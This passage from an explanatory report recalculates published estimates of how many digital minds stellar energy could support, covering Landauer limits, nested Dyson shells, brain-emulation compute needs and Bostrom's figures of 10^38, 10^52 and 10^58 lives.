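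Nesting does help if the computers are so far from the Landauer limit that their efficiency doesn't depend on temperature. The amount of computation then depends on how much electricity the shells can generate in total, and they can use the same energy more than once. A shell at 1,000 K can turn at best 83% of the Sun's light into electricity. Its computers turn that electricity back into heat, and a shell at 300 K can convert up to 70% of the heat leaving the first shell into electricity again. Wright calculates that five shells, with the coldest at 10 K, could use 3.6 times the Sun's output in total, and infinitely many shells down to the same temperature could use 5.4 times. However, the 10 K shell would need over two million times the area of a shell at Earth's distance. Two shells already give 1.5 times the Sun's output, and most of the further gain seems to require too much area to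 be worthwhile.

Even on the most favourable assumptions, a Matrioshka brain would multiply a population estimate by about five. Bradbury also wanted layers because computers made of diamond, silicon or superconductors have different maximum temperatures, so placing them at different distances from the star would let a civilisation use more of the materials in its solar system. Wright's analysis doesn't address this second reason.

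Nested shells also need different temperatures to work. In *Matrioshka Brain*, an article in an undergraduate physics journal, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) calculate that eleven shells of ordinary silicon panels would collect about half of the Sun's output. By their formula, the first shell would collect only 17%. But they treat all the shells as having the same radius, which would put them at about the same temperature. Shells can't extract work from heat without a temperature difference, so the other ten would add nothing.

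### From erasures to useful operations

Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003) cites Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, which is about 130,000 times less than the Landauer figure for the Sun.

The difference seems to come from the hardware. Bostrom's paper cites the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube, which would use sliding molecular rods to do logic and carry out 10^21 instructions per second. In his 1999 message, Bradbury quotes Drexler's figure for the heat from such machinery when densely packed, 10^12 watts per cubic metre. A computer the size of a sugar cube would therefore give off a million watts and carry out 10^15 instructions per joule. At that efficiency, all the Sun's light could power 4 × 10^41 instructions per second, which is close enough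 to 10^42 to suggest that Bradbury had machines like Drexler's in mind. Each instruction would use as much energy as 350,000 erasures at the Landauer limit.

Only some of that energy is waste, because an instruction erases far more than one bit. Suppose a computer multiplies two numbers in the standard 64-bit format, which has 53 significant binary digits. Long multiplication takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 products of single digits and about as many additions. Ordinary logic gates discard information at nearly every step. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The whole multiplication would take very roughly 10,000 erasures.

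With that many erasures per multiplication, 10^47 erasures per second would allow only 10^43 multiplications per second, about ten times Bradbury's figure. A circuit could instead keep its intermediate results, undo them in reverse order, and erase only the 53 or so digits it doesn't need in the answer. The same energy would then be enough for about 2 × 10^45 multiplications per second. Less precise arithmetic also uses much less energy, since multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16 single-digit products instead of 2,809.

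Without this conversion, dividing 10^47 by the number of arithmetic steps a mind needs may overestimate the population by a factor of 10,000.

Real computers are much further from the limit. The Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight, Eddison and colleagues' example, performed 6 billion arithmetic steps per joule. A single layer of their solar panels could power about 4 × 10^35 steps per second on such hardware. Each step on TaihuLight used as much energy as 6 × 10^10 erasures at the Landauer limit. If a step requires 10,000 erasures, efficiency could improve by a factor of 6 million. Centauri Dreams reports that Laughlin and colleagues think it could improve by a factor of more than 10^7, which is in the same range.

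Published estimates of the computation the Sun could power can therefore range from about 10^36 to 10^49 operations per second, even when they agree on the Sun's brightness. The lowest assumes 2017 hardware, and the highest assumes perfectly efficient erasure of bits on an impossibly large shell. Bradbury's 10^42 seems a reasonable central figure for arithmetic steps, although it assumes a machine that nobody has built.

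### Errors and heat

Operating at the Landauer limit also takes time because of thermal noise. A memory cell keeps its bit because an energy barrier separates its 0 and 1 states. The chance that thermal noise carries the cell over a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT) per attempt. To keep this chance below one in 10^20, the barrier must be about 46 kT, or 66 times the Landauer limit. The simplest kind of switch loses at least this much energy each time it changes state. A better switch recovers most of the energy by lowering and raising the barrier slowly.

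The machine then has to shed its heat. On Earth, air or water carries heat away, but in space the machine can only radiate it. A surface at 300 K radiates 460 watts per square metre. One of Drexler's sugar cubes, giving off a million watts, would need about 2,200 square metres of radiator at that temperature, nearly a third of a football pitch. At 1,000 K it would need only 18 square metres.

Bradbury recognised this problem. He quotes Drexler's remark that the heat from a full cubic metre of such machinery "exceeds any possible means of cooling". Even a piece the size of a sugar cube would need coolant flowing through it at close to the speed of sound, and pumping it harder would make the flow turbulent and waste more power. Bradbury therefore expected the radiators and coolant to far outweigh the computers. A square metre of collector at Earth's distance catches about 1,360 watts, enough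 to run 1.4 cubic millimetres of Drexler's machinery, which is about the size of a grain of coarse sand. "A computer with the mass of a planet" is thus slightly misleading, since nearly all of that mass would be panels, radiators and plumbing.

A swarm's energy supply and radiator area would limit its computation long before the quantum limit on speed did. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/(πħ) logical steps per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass, the limit is 5 × 10^50 steps per second. The Sun could not power that many steps if each one required an erasure.

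### Signal delay

Curtis and colleagues put the typical signal delay in a swarm around a Sun-like star at about ten minutes, and they think this delay may matter more than power in determining whether a swarm could work as one mind. No technology can shorten the delay, because signals can't travel faster than light. A large mind would probably have fast local processes and a slower layer that combines their results, and it would do as much work as possible near each computer before sending anything farther away.

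The difficulty is much smaller for a population of separate people, since each person could live on one compact machine or a cluster of neighbouring ones. The delay would affect only how they talk to each other. A digital person running at human speed would wait some minutes for a reply from the far side of the swarm, as astronauts on Mars would for a reply from Earth. For someone running a thousand times faster, ten minutes would feel like about a week. Fast societies would therefore have to be physically small, which is one more reason to build close to the star.

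Moving whole people would be harder than sending messages. Curtis and colleagues estimate that a radio link with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz would take around a day to transmit 10 terabytes, the contents of one large hard drive. For very large files, they suggest flying the data to its destination on a craft. Neither problem reduces the number of people a swarm could run, as long as most of them stay where they are.

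The workshop's main subject was the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. Gas falling into one can shine with 10^37 to 10^40 watts, and the lower figure equals the output of 26 billion Suns. The drawbacks grow with the power. Around a black hole of a million solar masses shining at its maximum steady brightness, equipment would have to stay about three light years away to keep to 300 K, so signals would take years to cross the swarm. Winds and harsh radiation could completely erode panels in under a million years. A civilisation that wanted many separate people rather than one enormous mind could get the same power far more easily from billions of ordinary stars.

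### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, and computing doesn't strictly require erasure. For example, a gate can replace the bits (a, b) with (a, a XOR b), where XOR is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so no information is lost. Reversible computing uses only steps like this. The machine works out an answer, copies it to blank memory, and then runs backwards to undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them. In principle each step could use far less energy than kT ln 2.

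Bradbury notes that a reversible computer spends time undoing its work and needs extra circuits to hold information that an ordinary computer would discard. It also has to run slowly, because in the usual designs the energy lost in each step is proportional to the speed. A machine running at a tenth of the speed takes a tenth as many steps per second and loses a tenth as much energy on each, so it uses a hundredth of the power. A civilisation could therefore run a hundred slow machines on the power of one fast one and get ten times as many steps per second. For a fixed power supply, the number of steps per second grows with the square root of the amount of hardware. For digital people, this would mean a larger population in which each person lives more slowly.

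Errors set a further limit. Wright points out that even a reversible computer has to correct them, which means erasing the record of what went wrong. If one step in a million goes wrong and each correction erases 100 bits, the machine can take 10,000 steps per bit erased. A swarm that can erase 10^47 bits per second could then perform 10^51 reversible steps per second. Nobody knows how low the error rate could go, so multiplying an estimate by a large factor to account for reversible computing is speculation.

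The computers needn't erase bits where they compute, either. In the exchange that prompted Bradbury's message, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that the computing core should never erase bits, but could send them to special sites at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. Bradbury found this very interesting but doubted it would be as easy as it sounded.

### Waiting for a colder universe

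Because the Landauer limit falls with temperature, a civilisation might be able to compute more if it waited for the universe to cool. In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilisations may already be waiting, which would also explain why we see no aliens. They called this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. As the universe expands, its background radiation cools in proportion, from 2.7 K today towards a minimum of roughly 3 × 10^-30 K set by dark energy. A civilisation that stored its energy until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits with it. At Ord's rate of one doubling in size every 12 billion years, the universe needs 100 doublings, or 1.2 trillion years, to cool that much.

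In a 2019 reply, Charles Bennett, a physicist who did much of the founding work on reversible computing, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argued that Sandberg and colleagues had tacitly assumed that a computer must dump its entropy into the cosmic background. The entropy can go into anything that isn't yet fully disordered, the simplest example being a blank memory tape. Swapping an unwanted random bit for a blank one clears the computer's memory and uses up one bit of tape, whatever the temperature of the universe. Waiting longer doesn't make the tape any longer. Bennett and colleagues point out that today's universe has enormous reserves that could absorb entropy in this way, so civilisations have no need to sleep.

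The reply seems right about the physics of waiting, but it doesn't bring back the lower estimates. If a civilisation can use these reserves now, dividing the energy in starlight by the Landauer limit at 300 K doesn't give a true maximum even today. All the light the Sun will ever emit could erase fewer than 10^65 bits at 300 K, whereas a black hole of the Sun's mass could absorb about 10^77 bits of entropy. Nobody has designed a computer that uses a black hole this way, so an estimate of what people might actually build shouldn't include that capacity.

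In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilisation could ever process more than about 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Dark energy accelerates the universe's expansion, which limits how much energy a civilisation can gather, and it also sets the lowest temperature at which that energy can be used. Krauss and Starkman divided the maximum energy by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, at that temperature. At 3 × 10^-30 K, their bound corresponds to somewhat under 10^68 joules.

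All the starlight in the affectable universe comes to at most 10^65 joules, which could erase about 3 × 10^85 bits at 300 K. The bound of about 10^120 erasures is larger by a factor of about 10^35. The colder temperature accounts for about 10^32 of that factor, and allowing energy sources other than starlight accounts for the rest. An estimate that needs more than 10^120 erasures is impossible on present physics. One that needs 10^100 falls within the bound but may still be unrealistic, because it would require either a trillion-year wait or a way of disposing of entropy that nobody yet knows how to build.

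## How much computation one mind needs

The number of digital people a star could support depends on how much power each one would use. Some estimates calculate this from the number of operations per second that a mind requires and the energy those operations would use. Others assume that a digital mind would use about as much power as a brain.

### Counting operations

Most operation counts start from synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A neuron that fires sends a brief electrical spike down its output fibre. At each synapse, the spike makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The usual estimate counts these events and charges a fixed number of operations for each:

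operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate × operations per event

In 1998 Bostrom estimated the computation one human mind needs from 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per signal, which he treated as five operations. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which he rounded to 10^17. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) uses the same figure but adds "or less".

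The firing rate in this calculation is probably much too high. Some neurons can fire over 100 times per second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. He therefore assumes an average of 0.1 to 1. With one spike per second, Bostrom's other inputs give 2.5 × 10^15.

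Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which together receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. The simplest model counts one operation for each spike a synapse receives, an addition that changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. Real synapses are unreliable and their effects take time to build up and fade, so he allows up to 100 operations per spike. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

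Working out when each neuron fires takes further computation, and the amount depends heavily on the model. A standard simplified model takes about 5,000 to 13,000 operations per second for each neuron, or roughly 10^15 for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million per neuron, or 10^17 in all. Some artificial networks trained to predict the behaviour of single cells use 10^7 to 10^10 per cell, so a whole brain would need 10^18 to 10^21.

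Carlsmith also looked at estimates that don't rely on counting spikes. One scales up from the retina, whose job neuroscientists understand fairly well, and gives about 10^14 operations per second. He trusts this less, because the retina may not be typical of the brain. Another uses the Landauer limit, under which the brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second at body temperature. (Carlsmith quotes 1.6 × 10^22, based on less than half the correct energy per bit.) This limits what the brain can do, but an inefficient simulation could need more.

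Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed. These figures cover only the performance of tasks, and he explicitly leaves out whether the machine would be conscious, matter morally or be the same person as anyone. A machine that only has to match a person's abilities might be much simpler than an emulation of that person, so 10^15 is a safer estimate for a capable AI than for a digital person.

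### The price of more detail

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. The table lists the levels for which Carlsmith reports their estimates.

| Level | What the program tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
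| Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals within cells | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | The condition of the cells' molecular machinery | 10^27 |
| Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

Bostrom's 2014 estimate of 10^58 lives assumed 10^18 operations per second for each mind, which is also the figure for a spiking network. Carlsmith suspects an error in the spiking network figure, because Sandberg and Bostrom's usual method would give 10^19 operations per second (10^15 synapses, each updated a thousand times per second, with ten operations per update).

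Most of the gap between these numbers and Carlsmith's 10^15 comes from how often the program updates each synapse. If the average synapse receives at most one spike per second, a program that updates it every millisecond does at least a thousand times as many updates as one that updates it only when a spike arrives. Updating only on spikes may not always be possible, since synapses also change between spikes as the brain learns.

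Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled specialists at a workshop on brain emulation, and most expected a successful emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The computation required differs by a factor of ten million between those two levels, and people who attend such a workshop aren't a representative sample of neuroscientists.

### What researchers have emulated so far

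A working emulation of even a simple animal would help narrow this range, because researchers could remove details from it until it stopped behaving like the animal. The obvious candidate is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Scientists have known its wiring since 1986. Carlsmith quotes Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm, as saying that no model captured even half of its behaviour. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposes the worm for "a first actual attempt" at a model built up from molecules, wiring and neurons.

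The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes existing simulations of entire small nervous systems and of simplified brains on the scale of a mammal's. But a simulation with the right number of neurons doesn't necessarily behave like any particular animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they reproduce the wiring well, but that researchers have done little to check their behaviour. It names experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle.

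*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains that an emulation needs a scan of how the neurons connect and the rules by which they compute and change. Scanning has advanced further than working out the rules. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, researchers have finished two complete wiring maps of adult fruit flies, each with about 140,000 neurons, whereas a mouse has 70 million. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and that checking the computer-traced wiring by hand would cost another $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron.

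To learn the rules neurons follow, researchers need to record their activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single neurons. They think it increasingly plausible that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, at a cost of a few hundred million dollars.

### Counting watts

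Estimates of the brain's power use range from about 12 to 20 watts. If a digital person used 20 watts, a century of life would take 6.3 × 10^10 joules, and the Sun's output could run 1.9 × 10^25 people at a time. This method doesn't require defining an operation or choosing a level of detail. Twenty watts is enough for a mind made of living neurons, but a computer imitating neurons might need far more power, and a better-designed mind might need far less.

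The two methods can give very different answers. At 300 K, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If each operation erases just one bit, 10^18 operations per second take

10^18 × 2.9 × 10^-21 = 0.0029 watts,

or about 3 milliwatts. That is 4,000 to 7,000 times less than a brain uses, so two authors who agree about the star, and even about the 10^18 operations, could disagree about the population by a factor of thousands.

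Most of this gap comes from assuming one erasure per operation. An ordinary 64-bit multiplication takes roughly 10,000 erasures, and if every operation took that many, 10^18 operations per second would need at least 29 watts, close to the brain's power use. The agreement is partly luck, since the 10^18 figure is so uncertain. The table shows how much the power needed for one mind also depends on the machine.

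| Machine | Operations per joule | Power for 10^15 per second | Power for 10^18 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 chip, 8-bit arithmetic at peak speed | 9 × 10^12 | 110 watts | 110 kilowatts |
| Drexler's proposed mechanical computer | 10^15 | 1 watt | 1 kilowatt |
| Landauer limit, 10,000 erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10^16 | 0.03 watts | 29 watts |
| Landauer limit, one erasure per operation | 3.5 × 10^20 | 3 microwatts | 3 milliwatts |

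The chip figures come from Shiller and use 8-bit arithmetic because Carlsmith guesses that this would be precise enough for synapses. If 10^15 operations per second are enough for a mind, a chip already on sale is within a factor of ten of the brain's efficiency. An estimate of 20 watts per person would then be cautious, since Drexler's machine would need only 1 watt. If a mind needs 10^18, the same 20 watts would be optimistic for anything except a machine close to the Landauer limit. Bostrom's 2003 inputs fall between these cases. He assumed 10^42 operations per second for each star and 10^17 for each mind, which works out at 38 watts per person for a star like the Sun.

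No plausible machine would help much at the most detailed level in the roadmap, which requires 10^43 operations per second. Even with only one bit erased per operation, this would take 3 × 10^22 watts, and the Sun's entire output could run only about 13,000 people.

### Running minds faster

Speeding up a mind doesn't change how many lives a joule can buy, provided that each operation still costs the same. Suppose a mind needs N operations per second at normal speed, each operation takes e joules, and a life lasts T seconds. At s times normal speed, the mind uses sNe watts but finishes its life in T/s seconds. The energy per life is therefore

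sNe × T/s = NeT,

and s cancels. A person who normally uses 20 watts would use 20 kilowatts at a thousand times the speed and live through a century in about five weeks. The same star could run only a thousandth as many of these people at once, but a thousand times as many generations would fit into the same period. (Whether a faster mind's experiences count for more is a moral question, which doesn't affect the energy bill.)

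Computers, including reversible ones, often waste more energy per operation when they run faster, so the same fuel would support more lives if digital people were run slowly.

### Memory

The formula leaves out memory, and Carlsmith warns that a computer with enough operations per second could still be useless if it couldn't store its data or move them quickly enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step.

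A rough calculation of the storage one mind needs gives a similar size. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. Recording which of 10^11 neurons the synapse connects to takes another 37 bits. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, this comes to about 500 to 5,000 terabytes. At the upper figure, each digital person would need 500 hard drives of 10 terabytes, weighing perhaps 350 kilograms in total. The Sun could power 1.9 × 10^25 such people at 20 watts each, and their drives would weigh more than three times as much as Jupiter.

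Denser storage would solve this. At one bit per atom, a gram of diamond could hold about a million of these files, and the whole population would need only a twenty-millionth of Mercury's mass. Reading the data fast enough would be harder. The brain stores memories in the same synapses that do its computing, whereas an ordinary computer spends time and energy moving data between its memory and its processor. An estimate that counts only arithmetic operations omits the energy spent moving data.

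### The simulated surroundings

Digital people would also need a simulated environment. Bostrom says that giving them experiences indistinguishable from typical human ones would take "not much more" computing power, because a computer would have to simulate only the relevant parts of their environment. It could leave out the atoms in a table, for example, because nobody looking at the table can see them.

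The eyes send the brain far fewer signals than its own neurons send each other. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, so even if every fibre in both nerves carried 100 spikes per second, the total would be 2 × 10^8 spikes per second. Carlsmith estimates that at least 10^13 spikes reach synapses inside the brain each second.

Working out what those signals should be takes more computation than delivering them. A high-end gaming graphics card does around 10^14 operations per second. If each person's surroundings needed one such card, they would add only 0.01% to the computation for a mind that needs 10^18 operations per second, but 10% for one that needs 10^15. For a mind that needs 10^12, the surroundings would take a hundred times as much computation as the mind itself. Bostrom's claim is therefore reasonable for the emulations he had in mind, but it fails for minds that need very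 little computation, unless they share their surroundings or live somewhere much simpler. Digital people who know that they are digital might accept a less realistic world.

### Minds leaner than emulations

The brain does enough computation for a mind, but a better design might need less. Shiller points out that the cerebellum contains a large share of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little to having a mind, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can live normal lives. He suggests that the parts of the brain needed for a mind might perform only 10^13 or 10^14 operations per second.

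He also considers minds that don't resemble brains. A language model uses about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, has 7 billion parameters. If processing 100 tokens counts as one second of thought, a mind of that size needs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second. By the same calculation, the largest Llama-3 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs 8 × 10^13, although Shiller's report gives 8 × 10^14.

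Replacing an emulation that needs 10^18 operations per second with the small Llama model would make the estimated population 700,000 times as large. Shiller claims only that a program the size of today's language models might have a mind in his sense if it were designed differently, not that today's models do. Neuroscientists can't confirm that such a program would be a person, so an estimate based on it relies much more on philosophy than one based on emulation.

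### Shiller's forecast to 2050

Shiller's forecast covers AI systems that people might build by 2050. He scores each system from 1 to 3 on his five outward traits and squares the total, so that systems with several strong traits score much higher. He chose outward traits because it is easier to tell which systems appear to matter morally than which ones actually do, so his forecast is not a count of conscious beings. A single computer that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred digital minds.

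He first estimates demand with a computer model that covers a range of products, including virtual friends, AI employees and inhabitants of simulated worlds. For each product, the model repeatedly draws random values for the date of the first viable version, the number of possible customers, the rate at which they adopt it, and the share of products that would qualify as minds. He assumes a 50% chance that nobody ever makes a viable robot pet. The table gives his totals across all the products.

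| Year | Sum of medians | Sum of means | Sum of high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The means are much larger than the medians because some unlikely scenarios include enormous numbers of AI workers or simulated people. The high estimates add up the 97.5th percentile for every product, as if all of them were extremely successful at once. Unless the products succeed or fail together, the chance of a total that high is less than 2.5%.

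Shiller then estimates how many digital minds could run at once. He projects the world's AI computing power, assumes a share of it goes to digital minds, and divides that share by the operations per second each mind needs. For 2050, his lowest combination of assumptions allows about 1,000 minds, and his highest allows 2 × 10^14. Between the two, the hardware projections differ by a factor of 30,000, the shares by 10,000, and the operations needed per mind by 700. His middle cases range from 3 million to 20 billion minds.

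He concludes that demand will probably limit the number of digital minds before computing power does, since companies could buy more chips if people wanted more minds. The share of computing power that would go to digital minds is also very uncertain. He uses a range of 0.001% to 10%, whereas the largest totals for a colonised universe assume that nearly all computing power would go to them.

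## Bostrom's estimates, recalculated

Nick Bostrom has published the best-known estimates of how many digital people could exist. In 2003 he estimated that each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster would lose 10^38 lives. In 2012 he estimated that the reachable universe could support 10^52 lives over all time, and in 2014 he raised that to 10^58. The last two figures cover roughly the same region, so most of the millionfold gap between them must come from something other than astronomy.

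### Lives lost per century of delay

For the 2003 figure, Bostrom needed only three inputs: 10^13 stars in the supercluster, 10^42 operations per second from computers around each star (Bradbury's estimate), and 10^17 operations per second for each mind. The calculation is

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

This is the number of minds that could run at one time. Because each life lasts a century, it is also the number of lives lost per century of delay. A century has 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10^28 lives. Bostrom rounds this up to 10^29, about three times what his inputs give, and later writes "more than 10^29".

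Bostrom also made an estimate for biological people, for readers who doubt that computers can run minds. If an average star supports 10^10 people, the supercluster holds 10^23, and each second of delay means about 3 × 10^13 fewer lives. Bostrom calls this estimate more conservative. It avoids any assumption about digital minds, but it puts more people around the average star than now live on Earth, and his later biological estimates assume far fewer.

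Bostrom used these figures in an argument about whether to develop technology faster or more safely, and he wrote that their exact size mattered less than the fact that they were huge.

### Ćirković's figure of 10^46

Bostrom's estimate replaced an even larger one. In 2002, Ćirković calculated in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* that each century of delay loses 5 × 10^46 lifetimes. He started from the supercluster's starlight rather than from a computer design. Its stars shine at least as brightly as 10^12 Suns, so they emit at least 1.2 × 10^48 joules per century. At 2.73 K, the temperature of space, the Landauer limit would allow that much energy to erase 5 × 10^70 bits. Ćirković assumed that a civilisation could use a tenth of this and that a person takes 10^23 bits, so he divided 5 × 10^69 by 10^23.

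Bostrom objected that Ćirković's calculation treats all the lost entropy as usable, although no known technology comes close to using it. He thought this was a bad assumption for a lower bound. The objection is slightly unfair, since Ćirković counted only a tenth of it. But the low temperature is a serious problem, because computers that absorb a star's whole output would need impossibly large radiators to stay that cold.

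The last step contains a bigger mistake. Ćirković took the 10^23 bits from Freeman Dyson, who meant the information a person processes in one moment of consciousness, or about a second. The number comes from body heat, because 200 watts for one second at 300 K is enough to erase 7 × 10^22 bits. Dividing by it therefore gives seconds of human life, and 5 × 10^46 seconds is only 1.6 × 10^37 centuries. With this corrected, Ćirković's method gives a sixth of the figure Bostrom offered as the cautious alternative.

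The two methods give similar estimates by coincidence. Ćirković assumes much more efficient computers than Bradbury does, but also much more computation per simulated person than Bostrom does, and these differences roughly cancel.

### A total for the reachable universe

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, moved from a rate to a total. (*Global Policy* published the paper in 2013, so some authors give that year.) The paper gives lower bounds of 10^54 years of subjective life for emulated brains, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. The result can be reproduced from the inputs in the footnotes.

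The first step is to count the stars. Bostrom uses a reachable radius of 4.74 billion parsecs (15.5 billion light years) and an average density of ordinary matter of 4.55 × 10^-28 kilograms per cubic metre. A sphere of that radius contains 6 × 10^51 kilograms, or 3 × 10^21 times the mass of the Sun. The footnote gives a "luminosity ratio of stars" of about 100, which seems to mean one Sun-like star for every 100 solar masses of matter. That gives 3 × 10^19 stars.

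The rest follows the 2003 method. Each star still powers 10^42 operations per second and each mind still needs 10^17, so 3 × 10^44 minds could run at once. Bostrom assumes that stars last 5 billion years on average and that no new ones form. Multiplying the number of minds by 5 billion years gives 1.5 × 10^54 years of life, or 1.5 × 10^52 centuries, which matches both published figures.

The paper also gives the total as 10^71 operations, which is wrong. It multiplies 10^54 by 10^17, but the first number counts years and the second counts operations per second. A year has 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the total should be about 3 × 10^78. A number of lives calculated from 10^71 would be too low, but the error doesn't affect the estimate of 10^52 lives.

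For biological humans, Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. With 3 × 10^19 stars, this gives 3 × 10^34 years of life, which the paper rounds down to 10^34, or 10^32 lives.

### The figure of 10^58

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the largest of the three estimates. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives its result as at least about 10^85 operations, equal to 10^58 emulated lives. The steps are:

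1. Probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 10^20 stars.
2. A Dyson swarm around each star could power 10^47 operations per second, or 10^67 for all the stars together.
3. A typical star keeps shining for 10^18 seconds, about 32 billion years, which allows 10^85 operations in total.
4. An emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, so a century of life takes about 10^27.
5. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

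Step 4 rounds the 3.2 × 10^9 seconds in a century down to 10^9. Without this rounding, the answer is 3 × 10^57.

A more serious problem is that steps 2 and 4 use different units. The 10^47 is the Landauer limit on bit erasures at 300 K using the Sun's power output, whereas the 10^18 is a number of arithmetic operations in a model of spiking neurons. At roughly 10,000 erasures per operation, the total falls to 10^54. Circuits that undo their intermediate results would raise it to about 2 × 10^56.

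The original figure requires each person to run on very little energy. If a star like the Sun powered 10^29 people, each would get 3.8 milliwatts, or 3.3 kilowatt-hours over a century, roughly what an electric oven uses in two hours. A human brain uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours in a century.

*Superintelligence* also estimates the number of possible biological human lives. If a tenth of stars have a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, each star could support 10^15 lives on average, and 10^20 stars could support 10^35. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) repeats this figure alongside the 10^58 estimate.

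The book adds that people could live in O'Neill cylinders, hollow space stations that spin to simulate gravity on their inner surface. This raises the biological total to perhaps 10^43 lives, or 10^16 people at a time around each star if the stations last a billion years. In the Solar System, Mercury alone could supply 33,000 tonnes of material for each person, and the Sun could supply 38 billion watts. The cylinders therefore seem much more plausible than the computers, which support 10^15 times as many lives.

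### Which inputs changed

The table shows the three calculations without Bostrom's rounding. The 2003 paper gives no total for all time, so its entry in that column uses the 2012 figure of 5 billion years.

| | 2003 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Virgo Supercluster | Everything light could reach | Everything probes at 99% of light speed could reach |
| Stars | 10^13 | 3 × 10^19 | 10^20 |
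| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^42 | 10^47 |
| Operations per second per mind | 10^17 | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Minds at one time | 10^38 | 3 × 10^44 | 10^49 |
| Power per mind, for a star like the Sun | 38 watts | 38 watts | 3.8 milliwatts |
| Duration | 5 billion years | 5 billion years | 32 billion years |
| Digital lives over all time | 5 × 10^45 | 1.5 × 10^52 | 3 × 10^57 |
| Average biological population per star | 10^10 | 10^6 | 10^8 |

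Between 2003 and 2012 Bostrom changed only the region, which multiplied the total for all time by three million. The published numbers differ by more, a factor of 10^14, because the 2003 number is for a single century and the 2012 number is for 50 million centuries.

Bostrom's 2014 estimate assumes roughly three times as many stars as his 2012 estimate and about six times the duration, but ten times as much computation per mind. It also assumes computers 100,000 times as powerful, which accounts for most of the increase. Bradbury's figure of 10^42 probably assumes machines like Drexler's, for which there is at least a design, whereas the 10^47 figure assumes machines that reach the Landauer limit. An author who quotes 10^58 instead of 10^52 is therefore mainly making a stronger claim about engineering.

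The figures in the biological row also vary. The 2003 estimate has 10,000 times as many people per star as the 2012 estimate, and the 2014 estimate has 100 times as many. All three are guesses about how many planets people could live on and how crowded those planets would be.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the published 10^58 and changes one input in each row. It uses energy per star instead of duration because longer-lived stars are usually dimmer.

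| Input | 2014 value | Alternative | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^20 | 10^11 (the Milky Way only) | 10^49 |
| | | 5 × 10^15 to 1.5 × 10^18 (rival civilisations take the rest) | 5 × 10^53 to 1.5 × 10^56 |
| | | 6 × 10^18 (probes at half the speed of light) | 6 × 10^56 |
| | | 10^21 (Ord's count for the affectable universe) | 10^59 |
| Operations per second per star | 10^47 | 2 × 10^36 (the supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight's efficiency) | 2 × 10^47 |
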